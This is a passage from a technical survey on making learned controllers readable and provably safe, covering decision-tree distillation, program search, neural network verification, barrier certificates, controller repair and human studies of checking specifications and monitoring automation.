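where x is the list of measurements, w holds a weight for each, b is a threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. The result y lies between 0 and 1, and the tree blends its two branches in the proportions y and 1 − y. A slight change in w now has a slight effect, so gradient descent works. But a person can't follow a tree in which every test uses every measurement and every branch contributes to the command. After training, those researchers therefore kept only the largest weight in each test and made the test all-or-nothing. The result was a different controller. On a simulated moon landing, where a score of 200 counts as a success, Paleja and colleagues' version of such a tree scored 226 before the conversion and −452 after it.

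They avoid this by making the conversion at every step of training. Suppose a test has weights (2, 1), a threshold of 1 and measurements (2, 3). The tree drops the smaller weight and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The result is above zero, so the tree takes only the first branch. An engineer can rewrite the test as "is the first measurement above 0.5?" The training program treats the test as soft only when it calculates how to adjust the weights. This makes the gradient an approximation, but the tree that collects rewards during training is the same one that engineers will read.

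They also replaced the fixed commands at the endpoints with short linear rules, so the tree doesn't need many fixed values to approximate a gradual change in a command. In one tree for the moon landing, a particular endpoint applies if the lander's left leg is off the ground, its horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and its angular velocity is above 0. That endpoint sets the main engine command to 2.1 times the lander's angle, plus 0.2.

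Paleja and colleagues compared these trees with networks and with DAgger copies on six simulated tasks, four of them in driving. The scores below are averages over five training runs. Each endpoint in the directly trained trees has a rule that uses two measurements, while each endpoint in the DAgger copies gives a fixed command.

| Task | DAgger copy | Directly trained tree (parameters) | Large network (parameters) |
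|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 777 | 1,000 (29) | 1,000 (67,329) |
| Moon landing | 185 | 258 (101) | 299 (68,610) |
| Lane keeping | 395 | 459 (125) | 478 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring road | 121.5 | 121.9 (125) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,249 | 1,280 (205) | 1,012 (83,458) |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,114 | 1,089 (125) | 1,104 (73,473) |

The trees come close to the networks' performance with a few hundred times fewer parameters. Paleja and colleagues say that the trees beat networks by 33% on the multi-lane road, but they compare the trees with the average of three networks of different sizes. The best of the three scored 1,240, only 3% below the trees.

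The linear rules seem to account for much of the advantage over copying. When the directly trained trees also had fixed commands, they beat the DAgger copies on three tasks and lost on the other three. Paleja and colleagues did not include VIPER in the comparison.

They also trained trees to drive on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. A tree with four endpoints and 49 parameters had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. A network with 862 parameters also had none. Another tree with four endpoints, which used one measurement per rule instead of two, made 30 unsafe lane changes. Both trees are easy to read, so readability alone did not make the driving safe. Ten drives are too few to show that any of these controllers is safe.

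Paleja and colleagues tested whether people could follow the trees by asking 34 participants to work out a controller's commands by hand from given measurements. Participants saw a tree, the same tree written as a paragraph, and a network. They were more accurate and much faster with the tree than with the network, and rated it as more interpretable. The paragraph did about as well as the tree. These results are direct evidence of simulatability, which most work in this field estimates from model size alone. But participants were asked only to calculate the commands, not to judge their safety.

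### Evolving rules and programs

Evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, generates many candidate controllers, scores them in simulation, and makes new ones by altering and combining the best. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves rule lists like the one for the tank. It randomly changes a threshold or a command, or adds or removes a rule, and its scoring penalizes complexity. Engineers can cap the number of rules in advance, which gives them more direct control over length than copying does. *BASIL* reports scores comparable to those of neural networks, but only on three small textbook tasks.

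Random changes work badly on programs because most produce code that doesn't run. Bosio and Mueller had a language model write the changes instead. Engineers supply a task description, a trivial starting program and a function that scores programs in simulation. In each round, the prompt contains two of the best programs so far and the first line of a new one, which the language model completes. The search keeps the new program if it scores well. Ten separate populations evolve in parallel, and the search periodically restarts the weakest ones from the best programs of the others. The language model receives no further training, and the finished controller runs without it.

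A run produced about 10,000 programs and took around 10 hours on one graphics processor. One task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The best program pushes in the direction of the swing until the pendulum is nearly upright, then switches to a linear rule. Another common result was a program that kept the pendulum spinning forever. Bosio and Mueller had to find a suitable reward by trial and error.

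The program for catching a ball in a cup was harder to read. It contained several tests for positions beyond 0.8, although the cup could move only 0.25 in any direction, so those lines never ran. Bosio and Mueller knew the cup's range, so they recognised the unused lines and removed them. A reader who didn't know the range would have spent time on code that had no effect.

A score does not show why a program failed. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the language model images of each program's behaviour as well as its score, so that it could look for the mistake before changing the code. On a moon-landing game and a car-racing game, they report results comparable to PPO, a standard method for training networks by reinforcement learning. They did not compare their programs with ones made by copying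 a trained network, partly because the network has to be trained first, which makes it difficult to compare the computation fairly. Their results therefore don't show whether searching for programs this way works better than copying a network.

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of prompting the language model on the moon landing, with about 45 requests each. Two methods gave the model little more than earlier programs and their scores, and averaged 9 and 6. The third added statistics on each run, descriptions of the failures and hints about the task, and averaged 67. With about 200 requests, the third method produced a 59-line program. Such code can be easy to read. In a simplified extract, the program fires the main engine if the lander is falling faster than 1.0 at heights above 0.6, faster than 0.5 between 0.6 and 0.2, or faster than 0.2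 below that.

Guo and colleagues counted a run as a success if it scored at least 200. Their program succeeded in 70% of runs and a PPO network in 60%, and they conclude that the program is more reliable where safety matters. The average scores suggest otherwise. The program averaged 144. If 70% of its runs scored at least 200, the rest must have averaged about 12 or less, so some of them probably ended in crashes. Guo and colleagues also note that the evolved programs tend to succeed clearly or fail completely. The network averaged 214, with a reported spread of 27, so many of its failures may have been landings that scored just under 200. An engineer would probably prefer the network's failures. During the search, Guo and colleagues scored each program on only ten runs. If the final figures also come from ten runs, the program succeeded in only one more run than the network.

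All three groups used language models from 2024. Much stronger ones are now available, so these results probably understate what the method can do.

### Cutting a tree down to size

Like the ball-catching program, copied trees often contain parts that contribute little. Ringer and Tokic prune these parts and, after every cut, check that the smaller tree's score is not worse by more than a set margin, which they call a non-inferiority test. Their most successful method counts how often the controller visits each part of the tree, removes a batch of the least visited parts, and runs the tree again. If the score drops too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

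The lowest score that a new tree may have is

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ).

Here R_prev is the score of the last accepted tree, Δ is the loss allowed per cut and Φ is an absolute floor. Γ is the original tree's score minus Δ, and it prevents one lucky score from blocking all later cuts. For example, if the original tree scores 200, Δ = 10 and Φ = 150, then Γ = 190. If the last accepted tree scored 185, the next must reach 175. If it scored 215, the next needs only 190 rather than 205. Small losses can therefore add up until the score reaches 150.

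This rule compares only average scores, whereas a statistical test of non-inferiority would also allow for chance. In the moon landing, the scores of individual runs had a standard deviation between 91 and 164, about as large as the averages, so the rule can easily accept a harmful cut or reject a harmless one. Even so, it reduced a tree from 1,024 endpoints to 32 while the average score fell from 237 to 206, just above the 200 needed for success. With 29 endpoints, the average was 185.

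Before any pruning, the copied trees scored about as well as their teachers on seven of ten tasks and better on one. On the other two, which involved simulated robots called half-cheetah and walker, they scored about half as well. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the limit of 1,024 endpoints was too low for these two tasks. Bastani and colleagues' tree for half-cheetah nearly matched its own teacher, but it had almost five times as many endpoints. The accurate trees that researchers have found for this robot are far too large to read.

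Removing the least visited parts is risky in a safety-critical system, because the parts that handle emergencies are seldom used. In the tank's rule list, rule 1 shuts the pump above level 9. In a simulation with a working outlet that starts at level 9 or below, the controller never uses this rule, so it would be removed first. The score would not change, and the shorter list would pass the test. If the outlet later clogged, rule 2 would keep the pump adding 2 units while only 1 drained away, and the tank would overflow. Ringer and Tokic check the score because they recognise that some rarely visited parts are crucial, but the check covers only situations that occur in the test runs. Engineers who prune a tree this way would have to include clogged outlets and similar faults in those runs, or exempt the branches that their hazard analysis calls for.

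### Camera images

Every readable controller described so far depends on named measurements, such as a level or an angle. A camera provides thousands of brightness and colour values, none of which means anything on its own. The linear rule that Ross and colleagues trained to steer the kart took three colour values from each of 475 pixels, so it had 1,425 weights. Although a linear rule is about the simplest form a controller can take, nobody could tell from those weights when the kart would turn left.

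The usual solution is to convert the image into named quantities first. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although its teacher worked from the screen image. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar method for other video games, where software finds each character or object in the image and passes its coordinates to the tree. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction to named quantities reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of the plant in those quantities anyway.

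In a video game, objects look the same every time, so software can find them reliably. On a road or a runway, the component that finds them would usually be a neural network. Engineers could then read how the controller responds to an obstacle 20 metres ahead, but not why the network estimated 20 metres. Hu and colleagues' car-racing programs used 96-by-96-pixel images, which suggests that a program can sometimes process simple pictures itself. But the track in that game is computer-drawn, and the programs did not have to handle rain, glare or a dirty lens.

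## Proving properties of a neural network controller

Even when engineers cannot interpret a network, they can inspect it by proving that its commands meet a specification, such as the tank's bound of 12 − x at every level x from 0 to 10. They use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on the outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. If those limits satisfy the specification, so does every output for those inputs.

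### Bounding the output with intervals

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The simplest way to bound such a network's outputs is interval propagation, which computes a range for each unit's output, layer by layer.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two identical units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and the output y = h₁ − h₂. The two units are always equal, so y is always 0. Interval propagation gives a different answer:

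1. x lies in [0, 1].
2. h₁ therefore lies in [0, 1], and so does h₂.
3. The smallest possible y is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so y lies in [−1, 1].

This bound is correct but loose. It allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, which cannot happen because both units depend on the same x. Interval propagation keeps each unit's range but discards the relation between units. If the specification required y to stay within 0.5 of zero, the network would satisfy it but the proof would fail. The looseness builds up from layer to layer in deeper networks. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), interval methods often give bounds that are too loose to prove anything when the input range is large.

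Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bound. For x between 0 and 0.5, both units lie in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the upper half gives the same result. Ten pieces give a bound of ±0.1. But if a network has five inputs and each is cut into ten pieces, the verifier has to check 100,000 combinations.

### Why tighter bounds cost more

A tighter method bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the verifier computes y = x − x = 0 and the bound is exact.

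The bounds are less exact when a unit's input can be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives a lower bound on y of 0.5x − (0.5x + 0.5) = −0.5, and the reverse gives an upper bound of 0.5. Interval arithmetic would give bounds of −1 and 1. If the verifier splits the range at zero, both units equal 0 on the left and x on the right, so it computes y as exactly 0 on each side.

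Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification, by repeatedly moving trial inputs toward a violation. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole range. If those are too loose, it splits the range and tries again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It stops when it has a proof or a counterexample, or when time runs out, which leaves the question open.

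An exact method can consider two cases for every unit, a negative total and a positive one. Once the cases are fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for exact solvers. Practical solvers consider both cases for as few units as they can, but on a hard problem they may still have to do so for many.

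### What current verifiers can handle

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits units only when it has to. Its main test was on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The designers had compressed a large table of rules by a factor of 1,000 into 45 networks with 300 units each. These were about ten times larger than the largest networks earlier methods could analyse. One property the solver checked was that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

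Some of those checks originally took days. The same networks are still a standard test, and the 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Participants vote on which problems belong in that track, so engineers may not get the same success rate on their own networks. Vibecheck, which two researchers made in two months with an AI coding agent, came second. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

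The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The control networks were much smaller. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, the safety-certificate networks have 1,000 to 4,000, and the network for stabilising a small drone has only 275. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because some of the image problems vary only a single pixel, while the safety-certificate problems require a property to hold in every state the plant can be in.

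Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, 58 from another and one from the winner. The right answer is usually unknown in advance, so a false proof may be discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require verifiers to write out their proofs. Engineers could then check each proof with a separate program, which would be better evidence for a safety case than the verifier's answer alone.

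### From one command to the closed loop

Two aircraft can collide even if the network commands a turn whenever it should, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft respond and what the network commands next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole feedback loop. They started from every near-collision state, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for paths that began with the aircraft safely out of range.

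The analysis assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that obey each command instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and it still found collisions. These assumptions strengthen the result, since a system that fails in ideal conditions can't be relied on in worse ones. But the result applies to the networks made from an early prototype, not to later versions of the system.

Most tools work forwards instead. In reachability analysis, the verifier takes a set of starting states and computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the controller is safe for the steps computed.

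Loose bounds are a worse problem here because each step starts from the previous step's bounds. The controller u = 10 − x takes the tank from any level between 6 and 8 to exactly 8. With plain intervals, a starting level in [6, 8] gives a pump rate in [2, 4] and a next level in [6, 10]. One step later, the pump rate lies in [0, 4] and the level in [4, 12]. The analysis now reports a possible overflow, although the real level has been 8 since the first step. A verifier that keeps the pump rate as a formula in x gets x + (10 − x) − 2 = 8. Most real plants have nonlinear equations, and the terms don't cancel so neatly.

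In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tried four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows five of the problems.

| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 s |
| Drone with 12 state variables | Reach and hold a set altitude within 5 s | One tool proved it in 33 s and another in 58 minutes; a third could not decide |
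| Aircraft with 12 state variables | Keep its sideways position and angles within limits for 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Be almost at rest from 8 s to 10 s | One tool proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide as specified |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | No tool proved it for all the specified starting states |

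The cart result is weaker than it may look, because cutting the range of each of the cart and pole's four state variables to 40% leaves less than 3% of the original starting states. The spacecraft controller appeared safe in simulations, but the bounds grew too quickly for the tools to confirm it.

How engineers train a network affects how easily they can verify it. Sasaki and colleagues included two controllers for a robot that must steer around an obstacle, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. The verifier CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and another tool could verify only the second. Engineers who will need a proof should therefore plan for it before they train the controller.

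### Lyapunov functions

The successful proofs in the table cover at most ten seconds of operation, while a tank may run for years. A Lyapunov function extends a proof about one step to all future steps. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the controller is running, and let x* be the target state. Engineers look for a function V that satisfies two conditions:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 in every other state.
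- V(g(x)) < V(x) in every state except x*.

V works like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. If V decreases at every step, the state approaches the target and stays near it, which control engineers call asymptotic stability.

Suppose the tank's controller is u = 6 − x/2. The next level is x + (6 − x/2) − 2 = x/2 + 4, which is half as far from 8 as x. If V(x) = (x − 8)², each step divides V by 4. This holds for levels from 2 to 10, where the command stays within the pump's limits.

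Even if V falls throughout some range, the state might leave that range. Engineers therefore look for a threshold such that every state with V at or below it lies inside the range. In the tank, V ≤ 4 means a level between 6 and 10. V never rises, so a level that starts there stays there. The controller also works from level 3, but this argument doesn't prove that. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a similar example in which a neural network holds an iron ball at a set height. A solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions, and the controller worked from a larger region than the proof guaranteed.

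There is no general method for finding V, so researchers often train a second network to serve as V and then use a verifier to check the conditions. It doesn't matter how they found V, as long as the conditions hold. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains the controller and V together and checks them with an extended version of the verifier α,β-CROWN. The extended verifier was up to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a widely used general-purpose solver.

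### Barrier certificates

A stable controller can still be unsafe. It might let the tank rise to 11 before settling at 8. To prove that the plant never enters a bad region, engineers can use a barrier certificate, which Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, define as a function that separates all unsafe states from all reachable ones. For a plant that moves in steps, a function B does this if:

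- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(g(x)) ≤ 0 as well.

The plant starts where B is zero or negative, and no step can make B positive, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes the states where B is zero or negative as an invariant set, which the plant never leaves once inside.

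The tank with the late pump shows why B can't measure only the distance to the limit. Let c be the command already on its way. The next level will be x + c − 2, so a suitable B is the larger of x − 10 and x + c − 12. At level 9 with a command of 5 on its way, B is 2, although the level is within its limit.

To keep B at or below zero, the controller's new command u must be at most 14 − x − c. A command of 2 or less always meets this condition, because x + c is at most 12 whenever B is zero or negative. To show that a network is safe forever, a verifier only has to prove that the network's command meets this condition for every combination of x and c where B is zero or negative.

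Researchers usually train a network to serve as B, check it with a verifier, and retrain it if the check fails. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and checking by building the conditions into the training error, so that an error of zero proves the conditions hold. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for learning a controller and its barrier together depend on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. Some safety filters also use barrier functions to change commands while the plant is running.

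### Turning a failed proof into a repair

When a proof fails, engineers need to change the controller, and the faulty command may come well before the violation. In the late-pump tank, the mistake was sending the earlier command of 5. Retraining might correct that command but could also alter others that were already safe.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, developed a method called ReachECO that finds the command to change and leaves most others alone. It works on a special kind of controller that divides the plant's states into a grid of cells and gives one fixed command in each cell. Gradient descent can train such a controller, as with an ordinary network, but the result converts exactly into a digital circuit. The repair proceeds as follows:

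1. Run a reachability analysis until some set of states might lead to a violation.
2. Search for other commands that would keep the plant safe from there.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search again, this time for commands that keep the plant safe for one step longer.
4. Choose a command for each affected cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, staying close to the original commands. If two requirements conflict, go further back.
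5. Repeat the reachability analysis with the new commands, from the earliest step they affect.

The method finishes when it has analysed a fixed number of steps or when the set of reachable states stops growing. In the second case, the controller is safe for all time. ReachECO then adds a small circuit that detects the changed cells and corrects their commands. Every other cell keeps its original command, so engineers can list everything the repair changed.

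Kresse and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. In the first, a car must not hit a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. Each controller took about 19 seconds when the method was given only a definition of a collision and one alternative action, full braking. It changed about 13% of the cells, and the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

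When the researchers also supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO changed 8% of the cells. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures until it passed verification changed 97%. A different retraining method, which did not have that set, never produced a controller that was safe in every simulated run.

The second system was the docking spacecraft. ReachECO certified that all three controllers were safe until docking, from a larger set of starting states than in the competition. Each controller took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third was safe in only 76% of simulated runs before the repair and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. The competition tools had failed to verify a different network. The fixed commands of these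 three controllers make reachability analysis much easier, so the result supports designing controllers to be verifiable.

In the third test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. It completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the reachability analysis found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed. Some of those cells covered states that almost never occurred in the simulations. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed a rare fault or was needed only for the proof, because the analysis used loose bounds.

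All three systems have few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when a mistake takes many steps to cause harm. Ordinary networks are also harder to repair this way. For the first car, Kresse and colleagues used an existing method to patch a ReLU network, but the verifier could not process the patched network, so they had no proof that the repair worked.

### What a proof leaves open

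A proof about the closed loop applies to the equations that model it, and the real plant may not follow them. Most methods for learning a controller with its barrier assume that engineers know the plant completely, as *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* points out. A small modelling choice can also reverse the result. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, three tools modelled a pendulum controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it brings the pendulum into a safe range in time. A fourth tool modelled the same network as reacting continuously, and found that it missed the deadline.

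Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by proving the property for a range of plants. If the tank's outlet may drain from 1 to 2 units per step, they can prove that the command never exceeds 11 − x. The proof covers a partial clog, but not a complete one, and the controller has to meet this stricter limit even when the outlet is clear.

Sensor errors need similar treatment. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.5, engineers can subtract 0.5 from the permitted pump rate, but that doesn't help if the gauge has stuck at 4. A camera's possible errors are hard even to specify. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. To make a proof possible, researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers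 only the images this network can produce, which may not include those affected by glare or a dirty lens.

The specification may also be wrong or incomplete. A controller that never runs the pump provably keeps the tank level at or below 10, but it also lets the tank run dry. The ACAS Xu property requires a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead, but it doesn't require the turn to avoid a collision. A verifier can't detect such gaps because it checks only what engineers wrote down, so someone has to compare the specification with what the engineers meant.

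## How well people check controllers and specifications

People make mistakes when they check a specification against what the engineers meant. A safety case that relies on their approval therefore needs an estimate of how often they make mistakes, just as it needs a failure rate for a pump.

Suppose 10 of every 100 specifications are unsafe, and an inspector approves 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. The inspector approves 81 safe specifications and 6 unsafe ones, so about 7% of the approved specifications are unsafe, down from 10% before inspection. A second inspector with the same error rates would bring this down to about 5%, but only if the two make their mistakes independently.

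### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Those rates are invented, and few researchers have measured real ones. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people check requirements written in signal temporal logic, a notation for how quantities may change over time. For example, G[0,20](x ≤ 10) means the tank's level stays at or below 10 from time 0 to time 20, and F[0,10](x ≥ 8) means it is at least 8 at some moment between time 0 and time 10. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable because every symbol has a defined meaning. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none reported a test on anyone other than its authors.

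The 62 participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home. In some cases there were red players to avoid, who never moved. A specification limited the routes that blue could take, and participants chose one of three answers:

- Every route that satisfies the specification wins, so the specification is valid.
- No route can satisfy it.
- Some route satisfies it but loses.

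Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and earned more money for more correct answers.

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants were also biased towards approving specifications. They judged valid ones correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning route.

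A reader can easily make the same mistake with the tank. The specification F[0,10](x ≥ 8) ∧ G[10,20](x ≤ 10) limits the level to 10 only from time 10, so it allows a controller to overfill the tank to 11 at time 5 and then let it drain to 10 or below by time 10. A reader who pictures only a sensible controller that fills the tank to 8 and holds it there may see that it satisfies both parts and approve the specification.

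Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Scores tended to rise with familiarity, but the correlation was only 0.28. The familiar participants were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An expert's confidence is therefore poor evidence that an approval is correct.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Considering every route that a specification allows is hard in any format. This explanation fits an earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite, in which students on a specification course recognised the symbols of a notation called Z 89% of the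 time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

The 45% is not an estimate of how engineers perform at work, because engineers know their plant and can take longer. The game was new to the participants, and approving an unsafe specification cost them only a small payment. Still, Siu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop describing formal specifications as inherently interpretable. For further research, they suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, which might avoid the bias towards approving, and showing example runs beside each specification. They also suggest training people to look for violations, as auditors do. The experiment did not test these proposals.

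### Drawing routes and asking for examples

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance. They asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each, this time only as valid or invalid. A control group just answered, while everyone else had to draw three winning routes on the grid before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". For about half of the people who drew routes, software checked that each route satisfied the specification.

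The average score was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing routes made no significant difference, with or without the software's feedback. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so 65% is not necessarily a better result than 45%.

The study could have missed a modest benefit. The groups averaged fewer than 20 people, and participants who gave up on drawing a route scored nothing for that question, even if they then guessed correctly. The exercise may also have encouraged the wrong habit of looking for winning routes, which an inspector inclined to approve would do anyway. Finding three winning routes does not rule out a losing one, and a single losing route proves that the specification is invalid.

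People seem to do better when software searches for the examples. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used the ASQ-IT system to ask about a simulated driver. They described a behaviour, such as overtaking another car, and the system translated it into temporal logic and returned matching examples. The paper reports that participants could write these queries and understand the results, although some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints on what the driver did along the way.

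Checking examples of a controller's behavior is easier than approving a specification, because a person only has to judge what is on the screen. An engineer could ask for runs in which the tank level rose above 9.5 and look at what the controller did next. But if the search covers only recorded runs, finding no overflow does not prove that none can happen.

### Working out a controller's next action

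Paleja and colleagues asked participants to calculate commands from a tree, and found that people can also follow a readable controller in a single state. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, set a similar task for 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. They fitted a decision tree to imitate a network that had learned to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In each of four trials, participants used the tree to work out the next action. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked how much they trusted the tree.

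The tree's inputs were 16 numbers that another network had computed from the screen. In one of the paper's worked examples, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 12 (8,494) is at most 14,173, feature 4 (531) is at most 2,305, and feature 2 (5,753) is at most 6,695.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can do the task correctly without understanding the game. The features have no stated meaning, so a reader can't tell from the tree whether action 7 leads towards a ghost. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but the study cannot show an improvement because all the participants worked from the same tree and there was no comparison group.

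*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports the same task with 50 participants. It charts the answers to each question but gives no overall accuracy in the text. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, which fit the tests in the earlier paper's tree, whereas the worked example for the new tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 1, 2 and 20. Participants therefore seem to have read the old tree, and their answers reveal little about the new one. The new tree as printed is also not quite the controller that the researchers scored, because they cut it to three levels to make it legible.

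A better test would measure whether people's predictions improve and whether they know when they are guessing. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a suitable score. Participants predict an agent's decisions in two rounds of four questions and give each prediction a confidence between 0.2 and 1. A correct prediction adds its confidence to the round's total, and a wrong one subtracts it. The final score is the second total minus the first. Someone who gets all four predictions wrong in the second round loses 4 points at full confidence but only 0.8 at the lowest confidence.

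### Michie's human window

In the 1980s, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a more demanding standard, that a person should be able to both remember a rule and work out its results. He called the range of rules that meet this standard the human window. A tank controller stored as a table of 10,000 levels and pump rates falls outside the window because nobody could remember it, although it needs hardly any calculation. A controller that simulates thousands of possible futures before each command might fit on a page, but it is also outside because it needs too much calculation to do by hand. The rule u = 10 − x is well inside the window.

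Michie also set out three criteria for machine learning. The weak criterion requires only that a program improve with data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols, and the ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people something they can use. Researchers now test the ultra-strong criterion by checking whether people who receive the learned theory perform better than people who only study the data.

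Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, found a case that meets the criterion. Participants could not work out a relation from examples but could apply it correctly after reading a definition that a program had learned.

Rules learned by a program can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game, some with rules that a program had learned and others without. The rules helped if they were simple enough to learn and took less effort to apply than working out the move directly. People given rules that didn't meet both conditions did worse than people who learned without rules.

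Neither experiment involved a physical plant, although choosing moves in a game is closer to control than recognising a relation is. For the tank, researchers could give some operators the controller's rules and others only recordings of the controller at work, then compare how many unsafe commands each group notices. Neither Paleja and colleagues nor Qian and Zhao made a comparison like this.

### Supervising a controller at work

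An operator often has to watch an installed controller and step in when it fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a poor job for a person. When little happens on a display, even a highly motivated operator can keep watching it for only about half an hour. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand also gets worse at it, but has to take over when something has gone wrong. And if engineers installed the controller because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

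Trust makes these problems worse. Automation complacency means operators stop checking a system because they assume it is working. Automation bias means they follow the system even when other evidence, including their own senses, contradicts it. For example, if the tank's gauge is stuck at 4, a complacent operator doesn't look at the tank, while a biased one still believes the gauge after seeing the tank overflowing.

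The evidence for complacency comes largely from control tasks in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice does not remove it. It gets worse when operators have other work at the same time, because they attend to that work instead of monitoring the automation. They catch a larger share of failures when the system fails more often.

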